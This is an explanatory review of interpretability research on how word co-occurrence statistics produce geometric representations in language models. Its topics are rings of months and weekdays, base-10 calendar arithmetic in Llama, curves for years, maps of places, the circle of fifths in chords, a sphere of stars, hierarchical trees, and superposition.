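Real words differ in many ways besides their season, so Karkada and colleagues added yes-or-no attributes to the model, such as whether a word is singular or plural. They proved that the seasonal waves remain eigenvectors as long as season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently. The argument about the gaps applies in the limit of many seasonal words, and the experiments with helper words suggest that ordinary English has enough such words.

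The counts for pairs of months are enough to predict the ring, but the ring can form without them because much of the remaining vocabulary contains the same seasonal pattern. Removing the ring would require removing that pattern from many words, not only deleting the passages in which months appear together. Karkada and colleagues showed this for word embeddings but did not train a language model on edited text.

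### Changing the month on the ring

The statistics could also produce a ring in the activations without the model ever using it. Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 weekday prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 month prompts of the form "Four months from January is".

Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. On the weekday questions, Llama got 29 right and Mistral got 31. GPT-2 got only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, although it has rings for both, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

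The researchers then intervened in Llama and Mistral at the token that names the starting day or month. They did this in four steps:

1. They reduced the activations to their first five principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each day or month to its place on an ideal circle.
2. They moved the activation to the place of a different day, for example from Monday to Thursday.
3. They replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of Monday remained.
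4. They measured how far the model's preference shifted from the old correct answer to the new one.

In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The effect disappeared after roughly layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

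The intervention also worked with the ring that the sparse autoencoder had found in Mistral without labels. At layer 8, using this ring shifted the preference by 2.01 points, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. The researchers also placed the activation at many points inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the direction from the centre identifies the day.

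These experiments show that the two models read the starting day or month from the ring, but not how they add the four months. A natural guess is that they rotate the point four steps around the ring, as small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic do.

### Llama adds in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month is six months after August, it instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. They used questions about months, weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly.

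To locate the calculation, the researchers trained a procedure to find a small set of directions that contain one piece of information, such as the starting month. They tested these directions by copying the activation's component along them from one prompt to another. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

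Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, such copying worked in more than 95% of cases for both the starting point and the offset. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and copying the answer worked instead. The model therefore combines the two inputs in this layer. The same happened for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Probes found no reliable ring at the final token, where the addition takes place, until layers 22 to 25. In the earlier layers, the ring was present at the token for the starting month, but the sum did not lie on one.

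Copying the sum between tasks gives the strongest evidence that it is an ordinary number. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. In the months task, copying worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly, and in all three tasks it worked at least 40% of the time.

In the opposite direction, they copied the result for six months after August into an unrelated sum, and Llama answered 14 or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these transfers gave the expected number, and none gave a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. When it answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the transfer still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. Many of its mistakes therefore arise when it converts the sum to a month.

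The sum has the same periodic components as other numbers in language models, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The researchers trained probes for these periods on ordinary sums and used them to change the sum in calendar questions. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers moved towards the chosen targets only when the researchers made the change ten times as strong as the natural signal. They take this as a sign that other parts of the activation also carry the answer.

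Much of the calculation depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward part of layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. Months and weekdays rely on subsets of the same 28. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifts some probability to the neighbouring months.

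Feucht and colleagues studied a different version of Llama from Engels and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the starting month at its own token, where the ring is, while Feucht and colleagues examined the final token, where the addition happens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ring seems to record the month, while a general system for numbers does the arithmetic. How the model converts August to 8 and 14 to February is still unknown. Feucht and colleagues also tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards.

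Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, asked whether parts of a model's calculations can be swapped between circular tasks. They worked mainly with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used seven tasks, including months, weekdays and musical notes. For each task, they found a small set of neurons in one layer that was enough to preserve most of the model's preference for the right answer, and these sets overlapped little between tasks.

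They then switched off one task's neurons during a different task and inserted those neurons' activity from their own task. The insertion repaired much more of the damage when both tasks required the same shift, such as two steps forward, than when the shifts differed. The difference was 65% of the original loss (95% confidence interval 47% to 84%). All seven tasks had circular representations, so the ring alone cannot explain why one insertion helped and another did not. The low overlap also differs from the shared neurons in Llama, a reason not to extend the base-10 result to other models.

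### Between Monday and Tuesday

The formulas describe a continuous curve, but the counts fix only the positions of the words. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the space between the seven weekday clusters described earlier affects a model's computation. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days, moved activations along it in equal steps at layer 2, and measured the effect near the end of the network.

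Steps along the curve had little effect near a day and a large effect between two days. In Llama-3.1-8B, the later layers were 3.7 times as sensitive to movement between days as to movement at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. One would expect this pattern if the model sorts activations into seven states and switches between them at a boundary.

But the ratios for changes in any direction were only 1.12 in Llama and 1.30 in Mistral, and the contrast disappeared in GPT-2 XL. The paper also cautions that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a distinct state.

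The *Manifold Steering* paper found that the output changes smoothly along the weekday ring. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, but when they intervened at layer 2 on the same prompts, the output changed in steps. The smooth change at layer 28 may only mean that the last few layers translate positions on the ring directly into probabilities.

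Gupta and colleagues also tested what the positions between days on the ring could represent. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" move towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring represents time continuously. When Gupta and colleagues used exact clock times in Llama, they found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts.

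The small shifts also had no visible effect on the model's predictions. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). The researchers also derived a direction outside the ring from "early" and "late", and a shift of the same size along that direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama represents the time of day mostly in dimensions outside the ring.

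Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not put the activation in the gap between the two days either. It stayed in the direction of one of them, but moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became equally likely. It ended up 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

Before any correction, the weekday clusters in ordinary web text were not clearly separated. The activations for one weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 times the radius of the ring, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues measured this shift by replacing the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six. After they subtracted it, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and the seven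 groups separated.

None of this contradicts the prediction from counts, which concerns only where the named days or months lie. But it is evidence against treating every point on the fitted curve as a meaningful time. Weekdays may be especially likely to form separate states, since there are only seven and each is a single token in the models tested. The 365 dates of the year would have much smaller gaps between them.

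### Weekday counts

The corpus evidence for weekdays is also incomplete. Karkada and colleagues mention the weekday ring among the findings they want to explain, but their tests use months, dates, years and US states. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* tests months, chords and stars. Neither paper reports a kernel for weekdays or compares a ring predicted from weekday counts with a measured one.

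Such a test would be easy to run. With exact symmetry, the seven days would form a ring with steps of 51.4 degrees and two overtones with steps of 102.9 and 154.3 degrees. The symmetry is less certain than for months because Saturday and Sunday form a weekend and may occur together more often than other neighbouring days. It is also unclear whether as many ordinary words are associated with particular days of the week as with particular seasons. If few are, deleting the counts for pairs of weekdays could damage the weekday ring much more than deleting the counts for pairs of months damaged the month ring.

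## Years, places, chords and stars: predictions for other concepts

The theory should also apply to other families of words whose co-occurrence counts have a symmetry. For years, co-occurrence should depend only on distance in time, and for places, only on distance on the map. For chords, it should depend on the musical relation between them, and for stars, on the angle between them in the sky. Researchers have compared predicted and measured shapes for all four families, but the evidence from counts is much stronger for some than for others.

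### Years

Karkada and colleagues studied the years from 1700 to 2020. In their Wikipedia counts, the M* entry for a pair of years depends mainly on the gap between them. The formula for an open line gives one wave for each principal component.

With the kernel width s = 0.5 from the earlier example, the first wave rises from about 1750 to 1970 and falls slightly before and after that period. The second is highest around 1860 and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form the horseshoe, with the earliest and latest years at its tips. The third wave falls until about 1811, rises until about 1909 and then falls again, so plotting it against the first gives an S lying on its side.

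These are Lissajous curves, like those for the dates of the calendar year. A point traces one when its horizontal and vertical positions each follow a sine wave:

x = A sin(at), y = B sin(bt + δ)

The ratio of the frequencies a and b determines how often the curve bends, and the offset δ determines how far it opens. The curves for calendar dates close because their frequencies are whole numbers, while the ends of the curves for historical years don't meet.

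The word vectors for the years traced the predicted curves for several pairs of components. Matching these curves is a stricter test than finding a single open curve, because a wrong frequency in either component would change the curve's shape. However, Karkada and colleagues compared the curves by eye and gave no numerical score.

The measured curves also have kinks at the years of the First and Second World Wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about these wars that the counts for those years no longer depend only on how far apart the years are. The prediction therefore fails around those years, where one would expect the symmetry to fail.

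Gemma 2 2B's representations formed a similar open curve for prompts such as "In the year 1776". Their Gram matrix had the predicted bands along the diagonal. It also had extra stripes because the tokenizer splits each year into digits.

The researchers also tested how well a linear probe can recover the year from the waves. They fitted probes to the word vectors of 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020, tested them on 60 others, and repeated this 100 times. As they added components, the error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years peaked when the number of components equaled the number of fitted years, because the probe could then match the fitted years exactly without capturing the general pattern.

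### Places

Psychologists connected word counts with maps before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. They compressed these counts into vectors, then arranged 50 large US cities in a plane so that cities with similar vectors were close together.

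One axis of this plane correlated modestly with longitude (0.29 to 0.61) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). The researchers found the same using direct co-occurrences of the city names.

Jones and colleagues, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020), controlled which words occurred together and found that traditional models of word statistics needed direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map. The ring of months, by contrast, survived deleting all co-occurrence counts between months. Karkada and colleagues expect their argument about a hidden season to hold for geography too. The difference may arise because the controlled texts contained too few other words associated with particular regions.

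For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated the table from a map instead of from counts. The entry for two states is 10 × e^(−d/20), where d is roughly the distance in degrees between their centres. They chose the constants 10 and 20 by eye and report that other choices hardly change the patterns.

The leading eigenvectors of this table are slow waves over the map. One might be positive in the east and negative in the west, while faster waves change sign more often. The researchers found similar patterns in word vectors from Wikipedia, in Google's text embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and in Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, they left out the first component, which reflected the number of tokens in a state's name.

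The evidence for states is weaker than for years. The prediction does not use the counts for the states, and many kernels that fall with distance would put slow waves first. The agreement is again visual, and the models' Gram matrices contain information besides geography. Still, the agreement shows that the leading patterns are compatible with a dependence on distance.

Karkada and colleagues calculated that, for a dense square grid of places, the theory predicts a bent sheet whose cross-sections are horseshoes, like the curve for years. This fits the bent sheet that Modell found in Llama 2-7b for places in the mainland United States.

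Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used Gurnee and Tegmark's data to measure how much information fixed word vectors contain about places and dates. For each name, Barenholtz averaged the vectors for its words. Linear probes on these averages explained 50 to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places and 42 to 57% of the variation in the death years of historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 91% and 84% for the largest Llama-2 model.

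Much of the remaining gap comes from names that several places or people share. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish these namesakes, matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on death years.

The language models beat averaged word vectors mostly by choosing the right country or century. Within a country or century, all the vectors ordered items poorly. Under the theory, a kernel that depends only on distance should also give the order within a country. If shared national vocabulary matters more than distance, two towns on opposite sides of a border will have less similar vectors than two towns the same distance apart in one country, so the symmetry will fail at the border.

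### Chords

A triad is a three-note chord. There are 24 major and minor triads, two for each of the 12 notes in an octave. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* reduces 371 Bach chorales to a sequence of about 24,000 chords and counts how often pairs of triads occur within three chords of each other.

Transposition moves every note up or down by the same number of semitones, the smallest steps on a piano. If this leaves M* unchanged, the entry for C major and G major equals the entry for D major and A major. The whole table then has only 26 independent values:

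- 7 for pairs of major chords, one for each distance from 0 to 6 semitones
- 7 for pairs of minor chords
- 12 for pairs of one major and one minor chord

Inversion swaps major and minor. If it also leaves the table unchanged, the values for major pairs must equal those for minor pairs, so 19 values remain.

Replacing the entries that should be equal by their average shows how well each symmetry fits. Transposition alone explains 83.0% of the variation in the table (R² = 0.830), and transposition with inversion explains 82.2%. Removing seven values therefore costs less than one percentage point. When the researchers shuffled the chord labels 2,000 times, no shuffle came near 0.822. Other simplifications also fit worse:

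| Assumption about the chords | Independent values | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One evenly spaced circle of alternating major and minor chords | 13 | 0.699 |
| Each major chord treated as the same as its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| Separate circles for major and minor chords, with one value for all mixed pairs | 15 | 0.440 |

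Each predicted plane contains one circle of major chords and one of minor chords. In the leading plane for Bach, moving up one semitone rotates a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it rotates the chord by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart, such as C major and G major, are therefore neighbours, an arrangement known as the circle of fifths.

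The symmetry allows five kinds of plane, and the counts determine which is largest. In the leading plane, the predicted and measured vectors have a mean cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. In the next two planes, the values are 0.94 and 0.80.

As with the months, these predictions come from averages of the table that produced the vectors, so the researchers also fitted the averages to some chorales and predicted the vectors for others. The table with both symmetries reached a cosine of 0.89 when fitted to 12 chorales, while the raw table needed about 50 to do as well. With half of all the chorales, the raw table did slightly better. The symmetry captures a pattern that recurs across Bach's chorales, and it helps most when there is little data.

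The circle of fifths also appears in ChordBERT, a transformer with 4.7 million parameters that processes chords rather than text. The cosine is 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels, but this prediction uses the model's own Gram matrix instead of counts. The researchers also chose the layer because its leading components strongly showed the expected pattern.

### Stars

The sphere of stars was first found in language models. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" and recorded the activations of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

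They then fitted a linear map from the first eight principal components to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. The sphere was clearly present in all but one model. The best results explained 65 to 85% of the variation, with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a constellation usually has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of the cut that a flat star chart would have where its left and right edges meet. A vector's distance from the centre of the sphere did not consistently reflect the star's distance from Earth. The results depended heavily on the prompts, and with general ones such as "the temperature of X is", the sphere disappeared from the first eight components.

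Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain their result, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* takes up this question. The theory predicts blocks of spherical harmonics, the waves on a sphere. The first block is the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found, and the later blocks contain higher-frequency waves, which they had not looked for.

Five of the seven models have these blocks in the expected order. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components mostly belong to the first block, partly because one of them also separates stars from constellations. The next four belong to the second block, and the third block comes after them. Mixtral-8x22B is a borderline case, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows only weak traces of the pattern. But when asked directly, gpt-oss-120b can state the positions of over 70% of the objects to within one degree,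 so a model can give accurate star positions without having a clear sphere at this point in its processing.

To look for the same pattern in text, the researchers collected 24 out-of-copyright astronomy books. They kept only the four in which M* correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects at a significance level of 5%. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. One of the four was William Olcott's *A Field Book of the Stars* from 1907, which leads the reader from one object to the next. The four books have 131,000 words in total and mention 39 objects often enough to count.

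| | Mistral Large 2 | Four star guides |
|---|---|---|
| First block: mean cosine with the prediction | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| First block: with objects shuffled | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Second block: mean cosine with the prediction | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Second block: with objects shuffled | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The choice of books makes the first block's result hard to interpret. The cosine of the angle between two stars is also the inner product of their positions on the sphere, so the researchers kept the books whose tables already resembled the Gram matrix of a sphere. They shuffled the objects only after choosing the books, so the baseline of 0.22 does not correct for this selection.

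The second block is a fairer test because the selection did not use it directly. The guides scored 0.39 on it, and 5% of the shuffles scored above 0.35, so the evidence is weak.

The pattern did not appear in general text. Counts from text8, an extract from Wikipedia 130 times as long as the four guides, had a correlation of only 0.01 with positions in the sky. Many star names, such as "peacock" and "mimosa", also have other meanings in text8. The researchers argue that the kind of text matters more than the amount, because most writing about stars does not take the reader around the sky.

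They attribute the gap between the guides and Mistral Large 2 to how little text the guides contain. To test this, they fitted a kernel to the guides, assumed it was exact, and drew random counts from it. At the actual size of the guides, 90% of the simulated cosines lay between 0.27 and 0.56, so the measured 0.55 was a good result for so little text. The simulated cosine reached the model's 0.92 with 32 to 64 times as much text, or about 4 to 8 million words.

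The training data of a large model could easily include that much stargazing text. But the simulation assumes that co-occurrence depends only on the angle, and it takes the kernel from the selected books. It shows that lack of data could explain the gap, but it doesn't show that the models' training text has the required symmetry. Most of that text is probably more like text8 than a star guide. Prompts about the night sky may lead a model to use what it learned from the relevant texts. This would fit the disappearance of the sphere with general prompts, but nobody has tested it.

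### Trees instead of curves

Many concepts have no order or position that could place them on a curve. An owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, so these words form a tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives the shape that the representations of such words should have.

WordNet is a database that links each noun to more general ones, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. On average, M* falls roughly exponentially with this distance. For a tree of organisms, the fitted kernel at distance d is 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), which shrinks to 29% of its value with each additional link.

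One example is a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Its symmetry is that swapping the two branches below any word leaves all the distances unchanged. One pattern gives "flower" the value 1, "tree" the value −1 and all the other words 0. Every other word is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so its row, weighted by these values, adds up to 0. The row for "flower" gives C(0) − C(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, and the row for "tree" gives −1.80. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, as is the pattern that separates "bird" from "fish".

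The pattern that separates all the plants from all the animals has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.7, because neighbouring words on each side reinforce each other. The largest eigenvalue, about 3.5, belongs to a pattern that has the same sign for every word and so does not separate the branches. Nava and Wyart proved that, for any kernel that is positive and falls with distance, the main splits appear in order from the broadest branches to the finest.

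They tested this on many 15-word trees with two branches at each step. They used word vectors computed from counts and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with that token's fixed unembedding vector. For both kinds of vector, the leading eigenvectors matched the prediction much better than with shuffled labels. The test left out words with several meanings and did not examine activations, so it does not show how context changes the tree.

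The result also offers a simpler explanation for an earlier finding. Park and colleagues argued that a model should represent "bird" as "animal" plus a change at right angles to it, so that the model can switch from bird to fish without affecting whether the word means an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors calculated from their fitted kernel. The right angles may be useful to a model, but finding them does not show that they arose for that reason.

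This also suggests that if the co-occurrence of dog breeds depends on their place in a tree of categories, their vectors should split into groups, such as hounds and terriers, instead of following a curve.

### Predictions made before looking in a model

Nobody appears to have predicted a new curved concept from corpus counts and then found it in a language model. Researchers knew that models represent months, years and places in an orderly way before Karkada and colleagues explained the shapes. Others found the circle of fifths in chord embeddings in 2021, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich found the sphere of stars before anyone looked for it in counts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reviews this line of work and lists months, years, geographic coordinates and hierarchies as the concepts it covers.

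The theory has predicted new details of known shapes. Karkada and colleagues present two predictions as new, the Lissajous curves and the rate at which a probe's error falls, and they confirmed both in word vectors. The higher blocks of spherical harmonics in the star representations are a similar case in large language models.

Bhalla and colleagues came closest to predicting a new curve. Citing the work on symmetry, they chose concepts that vary continuously, wrote prompts for them and examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. But the researchers did not calculate a shape from word counts. They also developed a method to find unknown curves without labels, but it searches for patterns in a model's activations and does not use a corpus.

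## How many dimensions each pattern receives

The same word vectors have to represent months, years, places and the difference between singular and plural. An embedding with d dimensions computed from M* keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, whichever concept they belong to. If each word has two vectors, as in word2vec, the eigenvalues are ranked by absolute value.

In the earlier example of the months, the ring has an eigenvalue of 2.09 in each of its two dimensions, and the first overtone has 0.80 in each of two more. The example here adds a yes-or-no attribute with an eigenvalue of 1.0. It leaves out the faster waves and the constant pattern, which would need a dimension of its own.

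| Dimensions | Patterns in the embedding | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half the ring | 60% |
| 2 | The ring | 21% |
| 3 | The ring and the attribute | 12% |
| 4 | The ring, the attribute and half the overtone | 6% |
| 5 | All of them | 0% |

The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues. With three dimensions, this sum is 0.80² + 0.80² = 1.28. If the third dimension went to the overtone instead of the attribute, the sum would be 1.0² + 0.80² = 1.64, so the attribute gets it. A single dimension can hold only one of the ring's two waves, so the months would lie on a line, where two months such as April and October can fall on the same point.

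In a real corpus, a pattern's rank depends on its eigenvalue in the table for the whole vocabulary, and every seasonal word adds to the eigenvalue of the seasonal wave. A weak pattern shared by thousands of words can therefore rank above a strong one shared by only twelve.

The formulas usually give the wrong absolute scale, so they cannot show whether a pattern of the months ranks above a pattern of the years. Finding their order requires computing the eigenvalues of the whole table numerically.

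Karkada and colleagues plotted these eigenvalues for Wikipedia. Most form a continuous mass around zero that ends in a steep drop. Many others lie beyond the drop, and the researchers suggest that these belong to the meaningful patterns. Discarding the small eigenvalues can even help, as in their maps of the US states, where word vectors with fewer dimensions showed the geography more accurately.

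### Wide and narrow kernels

The number of dimensions a concept needs depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. If it falls slowly, the rows for neighbouring months are almost the same, and a few slow waves reproduce them well. If it falls quickly, each row has a sharp peak at the month itself, which only a sum of slow and fast waves can produce, so the fast waves also have large eigenvalues.

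The next table shows the same calculation for twelve months with three kernels. The factor is how much co-occurrence shrinks with each month of distance.

| Factor per month | Ring's eigenvalue | First overtone's eigenvalue | Ring's share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (narrow) | 1.38 | 1.14 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 2.09 | 0.80 | 51% |
| 0.8 (wide) | 1.79 | 0.32 | 67% |

With the narrow kernel, the overtone has a larger eigenvalue than the attribute with eigenvalue 1.0, so it enters the embedding first. With the wide kernel, the overtone's eigenvalue is far below the attribute's. The ring's eigenvalue is also lower than with the middle kernel, because the months are so alike that the constant pattern accounts for more than half of the total.

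In the limit of a very narrow kernel, each month co-occurs above chance only with itself. All the eigenvalues are then equal, so the ring has 2 of the 11 equal shares, or 18%.

An exponential kernel of width s on a loop has eigenvalues 2s / (1 + s²kₙ²), where kₙ is the wavenumber. They stay fairly level until kₙ reaches about 1/s, then fall roughly as 1/kₙ². Halving the width therefore spreads the variance over about twice as many waves.

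### Reading a coordinate from the leading components

A linear probe's error is the share of the variation in position that it leaves unexplained. Karkada and colleagues proved that, if slow waves come first, the limit on this error for a concept with D coordinates falls as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of leading components the probe uses. D is 1 for years and 2 for places. The limit for loops is one case of this law.

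The law follows from approximating a straight line with a sum of sine waves. In the best approximation, the nth wave has an amplitude proportional to 1/n, so it accounts for a share of the variation proportional to 1/n². All the waves beyond the Rth together account for a share roughly proportional to 1/R. On a loop, each frequency takes two components, so r components cover about r/2 frequencies and the error falls as 1/r.

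On a map, waves can run in any direction, and the number of waves up to frequency R grows as R². A diagonal wave doesn't help the probe predict latitude, but it still takes up a component. The top r components therefore cover frequencies only up to about √r, and halving the error takes roughly four times as many components.

For many evenly spaced points, the formula guarantees an error below 10% with about 13 components for one coordinate and about 145 for two.

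The check on the years 1900 to 2020 agreed with the rate for one coordinate. The proof does not cover this result, because it applies only to closed loops and grids, and years form an open line. The researchers did not check the slower rate for places.

The law does not determine how much variance each wave has, because a probe can compensate for a small wave with a large weight. The check on years is therefore evidence that slow waves come before fast ones, but not that the formula predicts their sizes.

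### Do dimensions add up or multiply?

A word such as "skis" is associated with a season and is also plural. If a model needed one ring for singular words and another for plural words, each further yes-or-no attribute would double the number of rings, so ten attributes would require 1,024 rings.

In the model of Karkada and colleagues that combines season with such attributes, the dimensions add up instead. Because the influences are independent, their effects on co-occurrence multiply, and the logarithm in PMI turns the product into a sum:

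PMI = K(tᵢ − tⱼ) + A + β₁a₁b₁ + β₂a₂b₂ + ...

Here tᵢ and tⱼ are the seasonal peaks of the two words, K is the seasonal kernel, and A is a constant. The first word has attributes a₁, a₂, … and the second has attributes b₁, b₂, …, each equal to +1 or −1. β measures how strongly an attribute affects co-occurrence.

Each term has its own eigenvectors. A seasonal wave has the same value for "ski" and "skis" if they peak at the same time, while the singular-plural pattern has the same value all year. The two patterns are at right angles. A mixed pattern, such as a seasonal wave with opposite signs for singular and plural words, has an eigenvalue of zero and receives no dimension. Ten attributes therefore add ten dimensions to those for the seasonal waves.

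The eigenvalues also show how strong an attribute must be to rank above the ring. In the earlier example of a hidden season, two words with the same peak occur together 32% more often than chance. An attribute ranks above that ring if words that share its value occur together more than about 16% above chance, and words with different values occur together equally far below chance. This threshold is half the season's 32% because the season's strength is split between two dimensions.

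This separation is exact for PMI and approximate for M*. Karkada and colleagues derived it but did not test it on real counts.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They generated artificial sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, every process produced one of three or four symbols, and each combination of five symbols had its own token. Nothing in the 432 tokens showed that each one stood for five symbols.

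To predict the next token well, the model must track the hidden state of each process, which takes two numbers per process. Tracking the five processes separately requires 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

| | Separate tracking | Joint tracking | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total dimensions needed | 10 | 242 | |
| Dimensions for 95% of variance | 10 | 135 | 11 |

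Before training, the activations needed about 100 dimensions to reach 95%. The main model was only 120 dimensions wide, too few for all 242, but models up to 480 wide gave similar results, so a lack of space can't explain the low number.

The researchers also varied one process at a time to find the directions that each one used. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly. The static embeddings also had about 12 dimensions. This is the expected total if the dimensions for each process add up, since the three processes with three symbols need two dimensions each and the two with four symbols need three each, giving 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

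Shai and colleagues then made separate tracking a worse strategy by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. Because the model can't distinguish genuine tokens from random ones, its estimates for the five processes become linked, and ten dimensions are no longer enough for the best possible predictions. The models' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When 20% of the tokens were random, they stayed near ten. With more random tokens, they later expanded.

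These results support the view that dimensions add up, even in networks that learn by predicting the next token. But the predicted numbers come from hidden processes that the researchers designed, not from counts of word pairs. The researchers say it is plausible that larger models behave the same way.

### More patterns than dimensions

Under the eigenvalue rule, a pattern that ranks too low is lost. A neural network may be able to keep it through superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others. If few features are active at once, the network can remove this interference by subtracting a fixed amount from each output and setting negative results to zero.

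Most early work on superposition used unrelated features, for which overlap is only a nuisance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also reports that correlated features sometimes merge into one, which suggested a link with principal component analysis. Prieto and colleagues studied this link with their autoencoders and found that overlap between correlated words can be useful, because "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas".

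The twelve artificial months changed from a ring to opposite pairs at six dimensions, which is just enough to give each pair its own dimension, with one month on the positive side and the other on the negative side. An autoencoder that could not set negative outputs to zero kept the leading principal components at every number of dimensions, as the eigenvalue rule predicts. The rule therefore describes the nonlinear autoencoder only when it has very few dimensions.

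The researchers tested how well they could recover each word's presence in a passage from an autoencoder with 800 dimensions and 10,000 real words. They counted a word as recovered if they could explain half of the variation in its presence. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and a further 4,073 needed the nonlinear step. The other 5,400 or so did not reach the threshold with either method.

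Word frequency probably matters more in an autoencoder that has to reconstruct passages than in M*, which corrects for how common each word is. Getting a common word right reduces the autoencoder's total error more than getting a rare one right.

The number of dimensions at which a shape disappears also depends on the concept. The months still formed a ring with 1,000 dimensions. With more dimensions, the months moved to directions at right angles to one another, while the Roman numerals from I to X still lay in order. A missing ring in a wide network therefore doesn't show that the counts lack the pattern.

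The autoencoder can reconstruct a word, such as "Beatles", without giving it a dimension of its own. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the autoencoder could also use related words, such as the band members' surnames, and it explained more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" appeared. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word.

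Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can also favour such sharing. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 requires a sum of squared weights of about 10,000, while keeping the 200 leading principal components requires only 200. In the experiments, groups of related words became less distinct as the autoencoder grew to 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. Since language models usually train with weight decay, they may keep shared patterns at widths where these autoencoders lost them.

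Prieto and colleagues also found a ring of months in a two-layer transformer, which they trained to list the words that had appeared so far in a text. But they have no general formula for when a network will share directions and when it will separate them.

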